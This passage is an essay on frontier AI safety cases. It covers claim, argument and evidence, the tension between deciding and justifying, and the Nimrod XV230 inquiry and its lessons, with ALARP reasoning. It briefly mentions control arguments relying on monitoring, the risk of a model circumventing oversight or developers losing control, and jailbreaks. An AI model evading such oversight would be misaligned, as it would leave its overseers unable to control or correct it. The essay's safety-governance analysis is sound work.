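# Frontier AI safety cases: tools for deciding or documents for justifying

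## What a safety case is and the two purposes it can serve

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants since the 1960s, and the oil, rail and defence industries took up the practice later. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been trying to apply it to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. They are concerned with severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model.

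A developer can write a safety case to decide whether to train or release a model, or to persuade regulators, customers or the public that a release was sound. People often talk about these purposes as one because both require much the same material. But a good document for one purpose differs from a good document for the other, and a reader who has only the finished text may struggle to tell which purpose it served.

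### Claim, argument, evidence and context

Most writers on AI safety cases start from a definition in a British defence standard. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its equipment projects, repeats that definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

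Suppose a company wants to offer a chat model on its website and worries that people who cannot program will use it to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The claim is that the release will not enable such people to produce working ransomware. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim holds: this version of the model, running only on the company's servers, for one year. For evidence, the company trains a copy of the model to stop refusing harmful requests and gives it to twenty volunteers with no programming experience. After forty hours each, none of them has a program that locks the files on a test machine. The argument is that this result supports the claim because the volunteers failed despite having a more compliant model than the public will get and more time than a casual criminal would spend.

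Writing the reasoning out like this makes it easy to attack. Real criminals may be more persistent than volunteers, or somebody may later build a tool around the model that does the hard part. The trial may also be too small. If one novice in fifty could succeed with the model's help, a trial of twenty people would still have no successes about two times in three, and a popular product has millions of users. The case also depends on the context, and would no longer apply if the company later published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then download and run.

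Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give the parts slightly different names (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope) and put the burden of proof on the developer, treating the system as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise. Test results alone do not meet that standard, nor does a list of good practices that the developer followed. In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year. No trial with volunteers could measure a probability that small, so the case would have to rely heavily on argument. They expect early cases to use looser objectives, such as showing that a model stays below certain capability thresholds.

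The ministry also distinguishes the safety case, the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a particular time. Published AI safety cases are usually closer to the report.

### From nuclear plants to frontier models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant better, had to work out how to meet them and argue that it had done so. Fixed rules risk going out of date in an industry that changes quickly. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, the railways after two disasters in 1987 and 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli and colleagues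 concede that industries adopted the method because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006 despite its safety case, and the inquiry used the term "paper safety", which is still in use, for documents that declare a system safe while doing nothing to make it so.

Two papers brought the idea to frontier AI in 2024. In March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, asked how a developer could show that the probability of a catastrophe over a set period stays below some threshold, for which they offer 0.1% as an example. They sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond:

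- The robber is an infant. This is an inability argument: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- The robber is in jail. A control argument allows that the model might be dangerous if left alone, and relies on restrictions such as monitoring.
- The robber does not steal. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could do the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
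- The head of the security company vouches for the diamond. In a deference argument, a credible AI adviser judges the other system safe.

The ransomware case above rests on inability. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the list as models improve, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. They also applied their framework to internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff and systems use a model before or without public release, for example to automate the company's AI research.

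Buhl and colleagues, most of them then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, related safety cases to two documents that developers were already producing. The first is the safety framework, a developer's own policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. The research organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023 and later counted twelve examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The second is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues wanted a safety case to confirm that the developer had followed its framework, and also to argue that a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to deploy. They thought system cards arguably already contained inability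 arguments, which developers only had to make explicit.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, took up the method in the same year. Its staff planned to work with partners, including two frontier developers, to write "sketches" of safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. They admitted that nobody could yet write a full case for such models. The institute's alignment team has also used the format to plan research, breaking a broad safety claim into smaller problems and working on them in parallel (Pfau, 2025, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*).

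At the start of the programme, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included something like a safety case in their plans for future models. But no frontier company had published one as of January 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). Developers have since adopted versions of the method, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that work based on the 2024 papers concentrates on deployment and neglects the rest of a system's life.

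### Deciding and justifying

One purpose of a safety case is decision use, where the people deciding whether to train or release a model consult it and would change their decision if it had certain findings. The other is public justification, where it is used to persuade regulators, customers or the public that a decision was sound.

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article for AISI by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, is mostly about using safety cases to make decisions. In their scheme, a writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for flaws in it and either returns it with criticisms or passes it on to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. Some of their examples involve smaller decisions than whether to launch a model. An engineering team deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank could consult the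 case as it develops. An incident-response team that learns of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) on social media could check whether the case written at release had anticipated it, and use that to judge whether the existing safeguards are enough. Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases were, for the time being, most useful inside companies, and left sharing and publication for later.

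Buhl and colleagues (2024) give more attention to the second purpose. Where no law requires a safety case, they suggest a developer could still use one to inform major decisions, to manage risk throughout the model's life, and to build trust with users, governments and the companies that build on its models. A regulator might collect safety cases simply to learn what developers do. It might also require an approved case before granting a licence, as nuclear regulators do. The same document would then serve both purposes, since the developer would use it to justify a licence and the regulator would use it to decide whether to grant one. Or the regulator might review the case after a release to judge whether the developer was negligent.

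One document can serve both purposes. Britain's Ministry of Defence treats the safety case as the basis for managing safety and also as a way to show compliance with the law. This is reasonable because tests are expensive, evidence that satisfies a sceptical executive should go some way towards satisfying a sceptical regulator, and authors who expect outside readers may take more care. ASEMS also protects the decision by allowing a safety case to conclude that equipment is "not safe enough". A designated official, the duty holder, then decides whether to use it. The official would learn nothing from a safety case if its authors could only conclude that the system is safe.

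The two purposes first conflict over how candid a safety case should be. Suppose that three of the volunteers in the ransomware trial had come close to succeeding, and failed only because of an error that a competent friend could have fixed in ten minutes. The executive deciding on the release needs that fact more than anything else in the file. But a regulator might treat it as grounds to intervene, a journalist might write about it, and a criminal might use it as a hint. The risk of helping criminals is a good reason for confidentiality, and developers also have trade secrets to protect. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to contain proprietary and sensitive information, and suggest that companies consider sharing redacted versions. Unfortunately, outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

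Legal liability adds to the pressure. One of the ministry's reasons for wanting safety cases in writing is that common law gives written evidence more weight than spoken testimony. A written record helps a developer that acted on what it wrote. But if the developer recorded a doubt, released the model anyway and harm followed, a court could treat the record as proof that it knew of the risk. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to soften the text before anyone has decided whether to release the model. This is a prediction from incentives, and the strength of the effect probably depends on who edits the document and when.

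How long a safety case should be depends on who reads it. According to the ministry, the official who approves a defence safety case needs a concise summary, while a regulator needs much more technical detail. Buhl and colleagues add that a long and technical case can make it hard for third parties to see whether the regulator reviewed it properly.

A safety case can inform a decision only while the options are still open. Defence projects start theirs at the concept stage and report again before trials, before committing to production and before the equipment enters service. A case meant to justify a release to the public can be started the day after it. Internal deployment complicates the timing for AI, because engineers may have been using a model for months before its public launch. A case finished just before the launch may still inform that decision, but it would be too late to inform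 the decision to let engineers use the model.

A developer can also write separately for its two audiences, as OpenAI does with its safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own practice, including internal measures beyond what the law requires, and published a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The second framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, some that it has deployed internally. A developer could divide its safety cases in the same way. The internal text would then be under less pressure to satisfy outsiders, but they would have to ask how closely the public text follows it.

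### Five questions for a safety case

Readers can rarely tell from a safety case's wording which purpose it served. They can learn more by asking five questions about the facts surrounding it.

1. When did the authors write the case, relative to the decision? A case that they finished afterwards can explain the decision but cannot have changed it.
2. Who wrote it, and who challenged it? People who want a release to go ahead are badly placed to notice what their own argument leaves out.
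3. What finding would have changed the decision? If no test result could have stopped or altered the release, the tests played no part in deciding it.
4. Did the people who decided rely on the case? Even a sound argument makes no difference if those with authority never read it or had already made up their minds.
5. What can outsiders check? Where they can see neither the evidence nor how reviewers worked, they have to take the conclusion on trust.

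External review, the assessment of a safety case by people outside the developer, helps with several of these, provided that the reviewers state what access they had. Buhl and colleagues describe roles ranging from supplying one piece of evidence, to answering a specific question (by rerunning a capability test, say), to reviewing the entire case. A reviewer who sees only the finished text can find gaps in the reasoning but will not discover omitted test results. Clymer and colleagues propose going further by having third-party experts write an opposing "risk case", so that the evaluator hears both sides, as in a trial.

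Reliance is harder to establish, because it depends on what the decision-makers were thinking. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to be reliable evidence that at least the people who wrote it understood it, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. Time pressure and AI-generated documents have weakened that inference. They propose that the decision-maker write a short statement claiming to understand the case well enough to decide, list what he or she does not understand, and back the claim by showing that he or she can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code, and devised tests of the decision-maker's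 understanding, but nobody has taken the tests yet.

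## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and what its inquiry found

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed about eighteen months earlier. It listed the hazard that destroyed XV230, but nobody had assessed that hazard properly, and the Ministry of Defence had rated it "Tolerable".

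In December 2007 the government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to find out how this had happened. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is the source of the term "paper safety". The review was not a statutory inquiry. Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave's team worked in ministry premises and included staff on loan from the ministry. But Pennington, who had chaired a public inquiry, thought the conclusions and the naming of incompetent people left no doubt about the review's independence.

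### The loss of XV230 and its safety case

XV230 had recently refuelled in mid-air when the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil and gas industry conference that the cabin lost pressure within a minute and that a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the first warning. The crew could not reach the burning part of the fuselage, which had no automatic fire-extinguishing system.

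Fuel had escaped, most likely by overflowing during the refuelling, and collected in a bay next to one of the tanks. It caught fire there when it touched a hot-air duct that ran at about 400 degrees.

The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturers fitted the first duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning pack with another duct in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

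New regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. Work on the Nimrod safety case had already begun in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry group that looked after the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

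Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open", without a settled way of controlling them, and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air ducts, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work.

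At handover meetings in 2004, the company's representatives gave the impression that they had completed the work. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports, and the project team signed it off without reading them carefully. The team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

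### How the document came apart from the decisions

Work on the Nimrod's safety case began after the aircraft had been flying for more than thirty years, too late to inform the decision to build it. But the ministry could still choose to stop refuelling the aircraft in flight, change the ducts, or fit fire suppression in the bay where fuel and hot pipes lay close together. If the people preparing the safety case had taken hazard H73 seriously, they would have put these options to somebody with the authority to choose among them.

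Haddon-Cave's main explanation of why this did not happen is that nearly everybody involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and so treated writing the safety case as paperwork.

The assumption had some basis, because a long record of safe flying is evidence of safety, and often better evidence than an engineer's estimate. But the aircraft had changed during those thirty years. For the first twenty it had no permanent equipment for refuelling in flight, and the air force did not begin to use it heavily in places such as Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq until the late 1990s. It had therefore flown for much less than thirty years with the dangerous combination of hot ducts, airborne refuelling, hard use and old age. Its record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had not alarmed anyone.

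Outsourcing the safety case made it easier to avoid looking for flaws. BAE Systems had to search for them in designs by its own predecessors, and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft took no part. Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that very few staff at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, even knew the safety case existed. The ministry accepted it during "a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". By then, each of the three organisations could assume that another had done the checking.

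The project team was also under pressure to save money. In the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes a target of cutting the defence logistics budget's output costs by 20% in five years, amid repeated reorganisations. The team's leader told Haddon-Cave he had felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a layer of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted this as a partial explanation but not as an excuse. The leader and his colleague had given the safety case less attention than it needed because their superiors rewarded attention to other things.

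In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the project team completed the safety case four months later and listed the ducts as a tolerable risk.

### Twelve shortcomings of military safety cases

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's other safety cases, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He listed twelve shortcomings, several of which have a common cause.

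Many of the cases had no real reader. Consultants made them long, partly to justify their invoices and partly for what Haddon-Cave calls a "thud factor". The language was obscure, and minor hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones. Some cases existed only to comply with a regulation and followed such a mechanical format that secretaries in consulting firms had prepared them. The cases tended to conclude, as the customer wanted, that the equipment was safe.

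Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, had described seven "traps" of this sort, and Haddon-Cave recommends his list. Kelly considers the most dangerous trap to be treating the document, rather than a convincing argument, as the goal. Safety engineers often draw their arguments as charts of linked boxes, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and Haddon-Cave had seen charts that were yards long. Kelly warns that a big chart in several colours can make its authors and readers confident whether or not the argument is good.

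The wrong people often wrote safety cases. They worked in back offices, charged sums out of proportion to the risks, and might never have visited the type of aircraft they were writing about. The operators and maintainers, who knew the aircraft best and had the greatest personal interest in its safety, contributed little or nothing. Kelly adds that a safety case needs someone skilled at challenging its assumptions as well as someone skilled at building it, and that the challenger is usually missing. The Nimrod case had an adviser whose job was to provide that challenge, so appointing one is evidently not enough.

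Work on safety cases for older equipment started decades too late. Authors dug through old design documents, which Haddon-Cave calls "archaeology", and tried to show that the equipment was safe when they should have asked how it might not be. Later critics call this confirmation bias. Kelly uses the term "apologetic safety case" for what can result when a flaw comes to light after the design is fixed. Redesign would be expensive and embarrassing, so the authors argue that the flaw does not matter. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that should have existed when the system was new. They wanted authors to start from how people operate the equipment today, since that is where the risks arise.

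The cases also described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and deterioration, and nobody kept them up to date. Some sat on shelves, and others were in databases that front-line staff could not easily access. A mechanic who found a new kind of leak had no practical way to check it against the safety case's assumptions.

Audits might have caught some of this, but the auditors checked how a case had been produced, not its substance. Such an audit could have confirmed that the Nimrod had a list of hazards and the right signatures. Kelly describes a related trap, in which a chart contains the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably dealt with and a reference to the hazard log, but the log shows a less simple picture. Anyone who read the Nimrod reports could have seen the open hazards.

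### The same faults on the railways and in a butcher's shop

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, had already heard of similar problems on the railways in his inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. He began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started, and Haddon-Cave quotes them at length. Cullen found that railway safety cases were becoming bureaucratic, and that companies wrote them mainly to comply with regulations rather than as working documents for controlling risk. An assistant chief inspector of railways told him that using outside consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". Some senior executives who had involved their employees were surprised at how valuable the employees' contributions were.

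A former railway inspector said auditors would "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He thought the auditors might lack skill, but he also blamed the belief that they only had to check compliance with a safety case the regulator had already accepted. They seldom asked whether the case was adequate, so an operator could pass its audits by following a bad case that the regulator had accepted.

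Pennington recognised the pattern from his own inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of E. coli in South Wales, which infected 157 people, most of them schoolchildren, and killed one. The butcher responsible had a written plan for controlling food hazards. It contained false statements and physically impossible claims about how fast his meat cooled, and it left out the handling of bought-in products, where the fatal errors occurred. Environmental health officers inspected the business and failed to notice these problems. Such a plan resembles a safety case in that the operator analyses the hazards and an inspector checks the analysis.

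Safety engineers still worry about these faults. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current practice. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings and traps in its guidance for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). According to that guidance, the primary purpose of a safety case is to give those responsible for a plant the information they need to manage it safely. The regulator therefore ranks informing decisions above persuading the regulator itself.

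### Would a competent safety case have saved the aircraft?

Haddon-Cave states categorically that if the safety case's authors had worked with proper skill, care and attention, they would have identified the fire risks, somebody would have dealt with them, and XV230 would not have been lost.

The first half of the claim is easy to accept because the hazard was already on the list, as H73. It involved fuel, a very hot pipe and a bay without fire suppression, and a competent engineer could have recognised the danger without knowing exactly how the fuel would escape. People still disagreed about the source of the fuel after the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded, partly from new evidence, that an overflow was the most likely source, and he rejected the coroner's view. But he had no doubt about what ignited the fuel, and removing that ignition source would have helped whichever account was right.

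Remedies were also available in 2005. For example, the air force could have stopped refuelling Nimrods in flight. A ministry statement, carried by Wired-Gov on the day the Review came out, listed this among the measures taken since the accident.

Whether it would have done so is less clear, and Haddon-Cave's own evidence counts somewhat against him. In 1998 an airworthiness review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". An organisation that dismissed one candid report could have dismissed another, especially when the remedy might cost money or restrict operations during two wars.

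Still, the 1998 warning was about staffing and overstretch in general. A finding that escaped fuel could reach a 400-degree pipe, in a bay where nobody could fight the fire, would have been specific and checkable, so it would have been much harder to dismiss for lack of evidence. A named official would also have had to explain in writing why the aircraft should keep refuelling in the air. A competent safety case would therefore probably have prevented the loss, though "would have been avoided" is too strong.

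Haddon-Cave's argument benefits a little from hindsight. He knew which hazard had killed the crew, whereas the team that wrote the safety case had a long list of hazards to assess. But they were supposed to work through the whole list, and a catastrophic fire should have been near the top.

Critics of the Review have mostly challenged parts other than its findings on the safety case. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a self-published critique, objects that Haddon-Cave blamed a general for savings made after 1998, when the airworthiness budget had already suffered three consecutive cuts of 28% from 1991. If that is right, he was unfair to the general, but his criticism of the safety case is no weaker. The ministry would be slightly less likely to have acted on a better safety case, since the neglect would have started earlier.

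Others have drawn a stronger conclusion than the Review supports. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the inquiry found that relying on safety cases did much to cause the crash. Haddon-Cave did say that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. But showing that the Nimrod case did harm would require showing that somebody would have looked harder at the ducts without it, and people already believed the aircraft was safe before work on the case began. The evidence better fits the view that the case was a missed chance to correct that belief, and that the four years and £400,000 it took could have been spent on a proper inspection.

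The Nimrod shows that three organisations can approve a safety case that leaves a fatal hazard unresolved, but a single accident cannot show how often this happens. Inquiries follow crashes, so they rarely examine bad safety cases for equipment that never catches fire, or good ones that prevent fires. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* makes a related complaint, that a paper by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and critic of safety cases, gives too much space to this one well-known failure. Haddon-Cave's findings about other military safety cases make the Nimrod look less exceptional, but they concern one ministry over a few years, when it was cutting costs and had only just begun requiring safety cases.

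In the Review, Haddon-Cave advised the ministry to keep safety cases, but to make them slimmer and rename them "risk cases". In 2017 he still called them "invaluable tools in modern risk management". He complained that people had used them as a "comfort blanket".

### The five questions for Nimrod

1. The authors finished the case more than thirty-five years after the first Nimrod entered service and about eighteen months before the fire. That was far too late to influence the design, but early enough to change how the air force used the aircraft.
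2. The manufacturer wrote most of it and the customer finished it. QinetiQ should have challenged them both, but it never clarified what its role was and sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting. The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.
3. A rating worse than "Tolerable" for H73 ought to have forced somebody to act. But the team that chose the rating was the same team that was under orders to save money.
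4. The people who kept the Nimrod flying relied on its record. They took comfort from having a safety case, which is different from relying on what was in it, and most of those at Kinloss did not know that they had one.
5. Outsiders could check very little before the accident. They learned how many hazards the authors had left open from an inquiry that reported three years after fourteen people had died.

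Although hot ducts, leaking fuel and thirty years of wear and modification are problems specific to aircraft, any organisation can have reports that nobody reads, an author with reasons to find no fault, and a sign-off that nobody expects to be refused.

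## Proposals to keep safety cases short, proportionate and up to date

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to replace its shelves of safety documents with one concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft. A single register of risks would support it, and the ministry would keep it up to date for as long as the aircraft flew. As Haddon-Cave repeated in his 2017 speech, the armed services or their regulator were to write it themselves instead of paying industry to do so, and the people who fly and repair the aircraft were to have a major role. He chose the new name to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, and that they should not assume safety. (Clymer and colleagues later used "risk case" for something else, an opposing case by outside experts.)

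He shared the concerns of Kelly and McDermid, who thought the document should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". No system is absolutely safe, and most enter service with limits on their use. An author who has to show that risks are controlled must list them, explain what controls each one and admit where a control is inadequate. Kelly and McDermid wanted senior managers to use that list to decide which risks to accept and where to spend money on reducing them. The Nimrod's hazard H73, a possible catastrophe that nobody had yet controlled, would have been near the top of such a list.

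### The six principles applied to an AI developer

Haddon-Cave proposed six principles for the new documents, abbreviated as SHAPED. He meant them for aircraft, but a company that trains frontier models could also follow them.

- Succinct. The executive deciding on a release should be able to read the case before the meeting. For the ransomware example, four pages might be enough for the claim, the volunteers' results, the near misses and the conditions under which the claim would stop holding.
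- Home-grown. The developer's own staff would write the case, including the engineers who run the model and the analysts who read reports of abuse. Consultants would not. Nor, arguably, should a language model, if nobody at the company then worked through its draft, because the staff would again have skipped the thinking.
- Accessible. An engineer on call at night should be able to open it. This is harder than it sounds, since the case may describe how to defeat the model's safeguards, and a company has good reason to restrict that material. It might have to keep the most sensitive methods in a separate file.
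- Proportionate. The effort should match the risk, so rude replies to customers should not get as much space as help with a biological weapon.
- Easy to understand. A score of 34% on a benchmark means little to most executives until the authors explain whether a novice with that much help could do any harm.
- Document-lite. Test logs and transcripts would stay where the engineers already keep them, with links from the case. Nobody would copy them in to make it look thorough.

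A developer could adopt five of these proposals with fairly little effort. Proportionality is harder because it requires some idea of how large the risk is.

### What the ministry and the nuclear regulator adopted

The ministry accepted Haddon-Cave's main structural proposal, a single independent regulator for military aviation, and the Military Aviation Authority opened in April 2010. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* compares the ministry's 2009 promises with what the panel found in 2012. The ministry had named "duty holders" at several levels of command and given them personal letters of authority, so that an identifiable person was responsible for the risk to life from each aircraft. Duty holders told the panel that the rewritten regulations were more concise and easier to find, although the first batch caused a "bow wave" of work. The authority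 had never been fully staffed.

The name "risk case" did not catch on. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* still uses the term "safety case", and still defines one as a compelling case that an aircraft "is safe". Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own the risk case, but the authority requires the people accountable for the risk to use a safety case to show how they manage it. The authority's arrangement seems better, since a regulator that owned the case would be a poor critic of it.

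The old faults persisted for some time after the reform. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were "all too often" stores of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. Its auditors found that people understood safety cases poorly, especially while the ministry was buying new aircraft, and teams responsible for equipment often still led the work. The authority commissioned a study, which reported in 2016, and accepted its recommendations. These included letting safety requirements influence what the ministry buys and allowing the regulator to endorse a case at key points in a programme, before the aircraft goes on the military register.

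*LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019) is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide to inspecting how nuclear operators produce their safety cases. It observes that in the Nimrod case the ministry had appeared to have a robust process, with independent assessment, but that an assumption of safety had undermined it. Inspectors therefore examine behaviour as well as the written procedure. They ask senior managers whether they would delay a programme if a problem arose with its safety case, and whether they can give examples. They also look for checks against tight deadlines, commercial pressure and incentive schemes, any of which can weaken several steps of the process at once.

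A nuclear operator must also have each case reviewed by competent people who did not help to produce it. If those reviewers keep finding serious problems, ONR takes this as a sign that the earlier steps are failing. These checks would suit an AI developer with little change. If a company could name a launch it postponed because of its safety case, that would be better evidence that it uses the case to make decisions than any description of its procedures.

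### Matching effort to risk

British safety law requires organisations to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The idea comes from a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board worker. In the judgment, as quoted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

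*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found that all had adopted this idea, which divides risks into three bands. A system may not run if its risks fall in the highest band, and risks in the lowest band need no further action. In the middle band, the operator may continue only after taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same arrangement as one way to set limits for AI.

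UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, gives the test as a formula. A precaution is not worth taking if

costs ÷ benefits > DF,

where DF, the disproportion factor, expresses how heavily the rule favours safety. HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from a rule of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

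Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million and would reduce the chance of a £1 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The expected benefit is £1 million, half the cost. With a gross disproportion factor of 3, the company must pay for the safeguard because it costs less than three times the benefit. If the safeguard reduced the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit would be £10,000 and the cost 200 times as large. The company could then refuse, even with a factor of 10.

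The answer changes where the safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,500. With a factor of 10 instead of 3, it would change at 1 in 5,000. The choice of factor therefore matters much less than the estimate of the reduction, which for frontier models could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. One competent person might estimate 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, and no experiment either could run this year would settle it. A track record would not help much either, because showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 1,000 years takes about 3,000 years of operation without it, added up across similar systems.

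The method works better for narrower uses. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies it to complex models, including neural networks, that engineers use in safety-critical work. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, so a model can be compared with other ways of doing the same job. This comparison is harder for a general-purpose model, which has millions of uses and often no established alternative.

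ALARP also gives strange results when the harm is extremely large. Suppose the disaster is the death of all eight billion people, and we value each life at £2 million. With a factor of 3, a company would have to buy the £2 million safeguard if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 24 billion. It would have to give up a trillion pounds' worth of AI if this reduced the chance by more than 1 in 48,000. Some people will see this as a good reason to give up the trillion pounds. Others will think the calculation shouldn't be trusted for harms this large. Either way, the result depends on how much the chance of extinction would fall, which nobody knows.

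ALARP also faces the ethical objection, reported by Sujan and colleagues, that it treats some preventable accidents as acceptable because preventing them costs too much. British Rail was much criticised for deciding on such grounds not to fit automatic train protection across its network. The objection is strongest when the victims had no part in the activity, as would be true of most victims of a catastrophe caused by AI.

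A developer therefore needs other ways to decide how much work a safety case deserves. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, describes the "McDermid Square", a method from a British defence standard that needs no probability. It plots the novelty of the problem against the novelty of the solution. The more novel they are, the more argument, evidence and independent scrutiny the case needs. A frontier model would usually score high on both, which is probably right but does little to distinguish one release from the next.

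Capability thresholds can separate systems that need only a short safety case from those that need a fuller one. Buhl and colleagues suggest that cases for current systems could rest on the arguments already implicit in safety frameworks, while cases for much more dangerous systems could rest on arguments about control or trustworthiness. Developers can test capabilities rather than guess probabilities, which is a great advantage. However, a model just under the threshold gets a thin case even though the test may have underestimated its capabilities, so a developer would be wise to start the fuller case while a model is still some way below the threshold.

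The effort put into a safety case could also depend on who can use the model and what the model can access. Twenty employees using a model on isolated machines present less risk than millions of customers do. But an internal agent with permission to change the company's code may warrant a longer case than a public chatbot that can only write text.

The last consideration is whether the developer can undo a release. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A less detailed safety case is therefore easier to defend for a hosted model, provided that someone monitors the model and has the authority to switch it off. Even then, the harm may be permanent, because nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once a user has copied them.

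Together these would give reasonable answers in ordinary cases. A small update to a hosted model far below every threshold might need two pages, while publishing the weights of a model near a threshold would need a full case with outside reviewers. But they cannot tell a developer when to stop adding safeguards, as ALARP does. Part of ALARP might still help with that. Sujan and colleagues note that HSE tells companies to start from good practice in their industry and to use cost-benefit analysis afterwards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise expects an operator that departs from good practice to identify where, and to show that following it would be grossly disproportionate. A regulator could ask an AI developer why it lacks a safeguard that its competitors use, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. However, the competitors would then be setting the standard, and all of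 them might be doing too little.

### Keeping the case up to date

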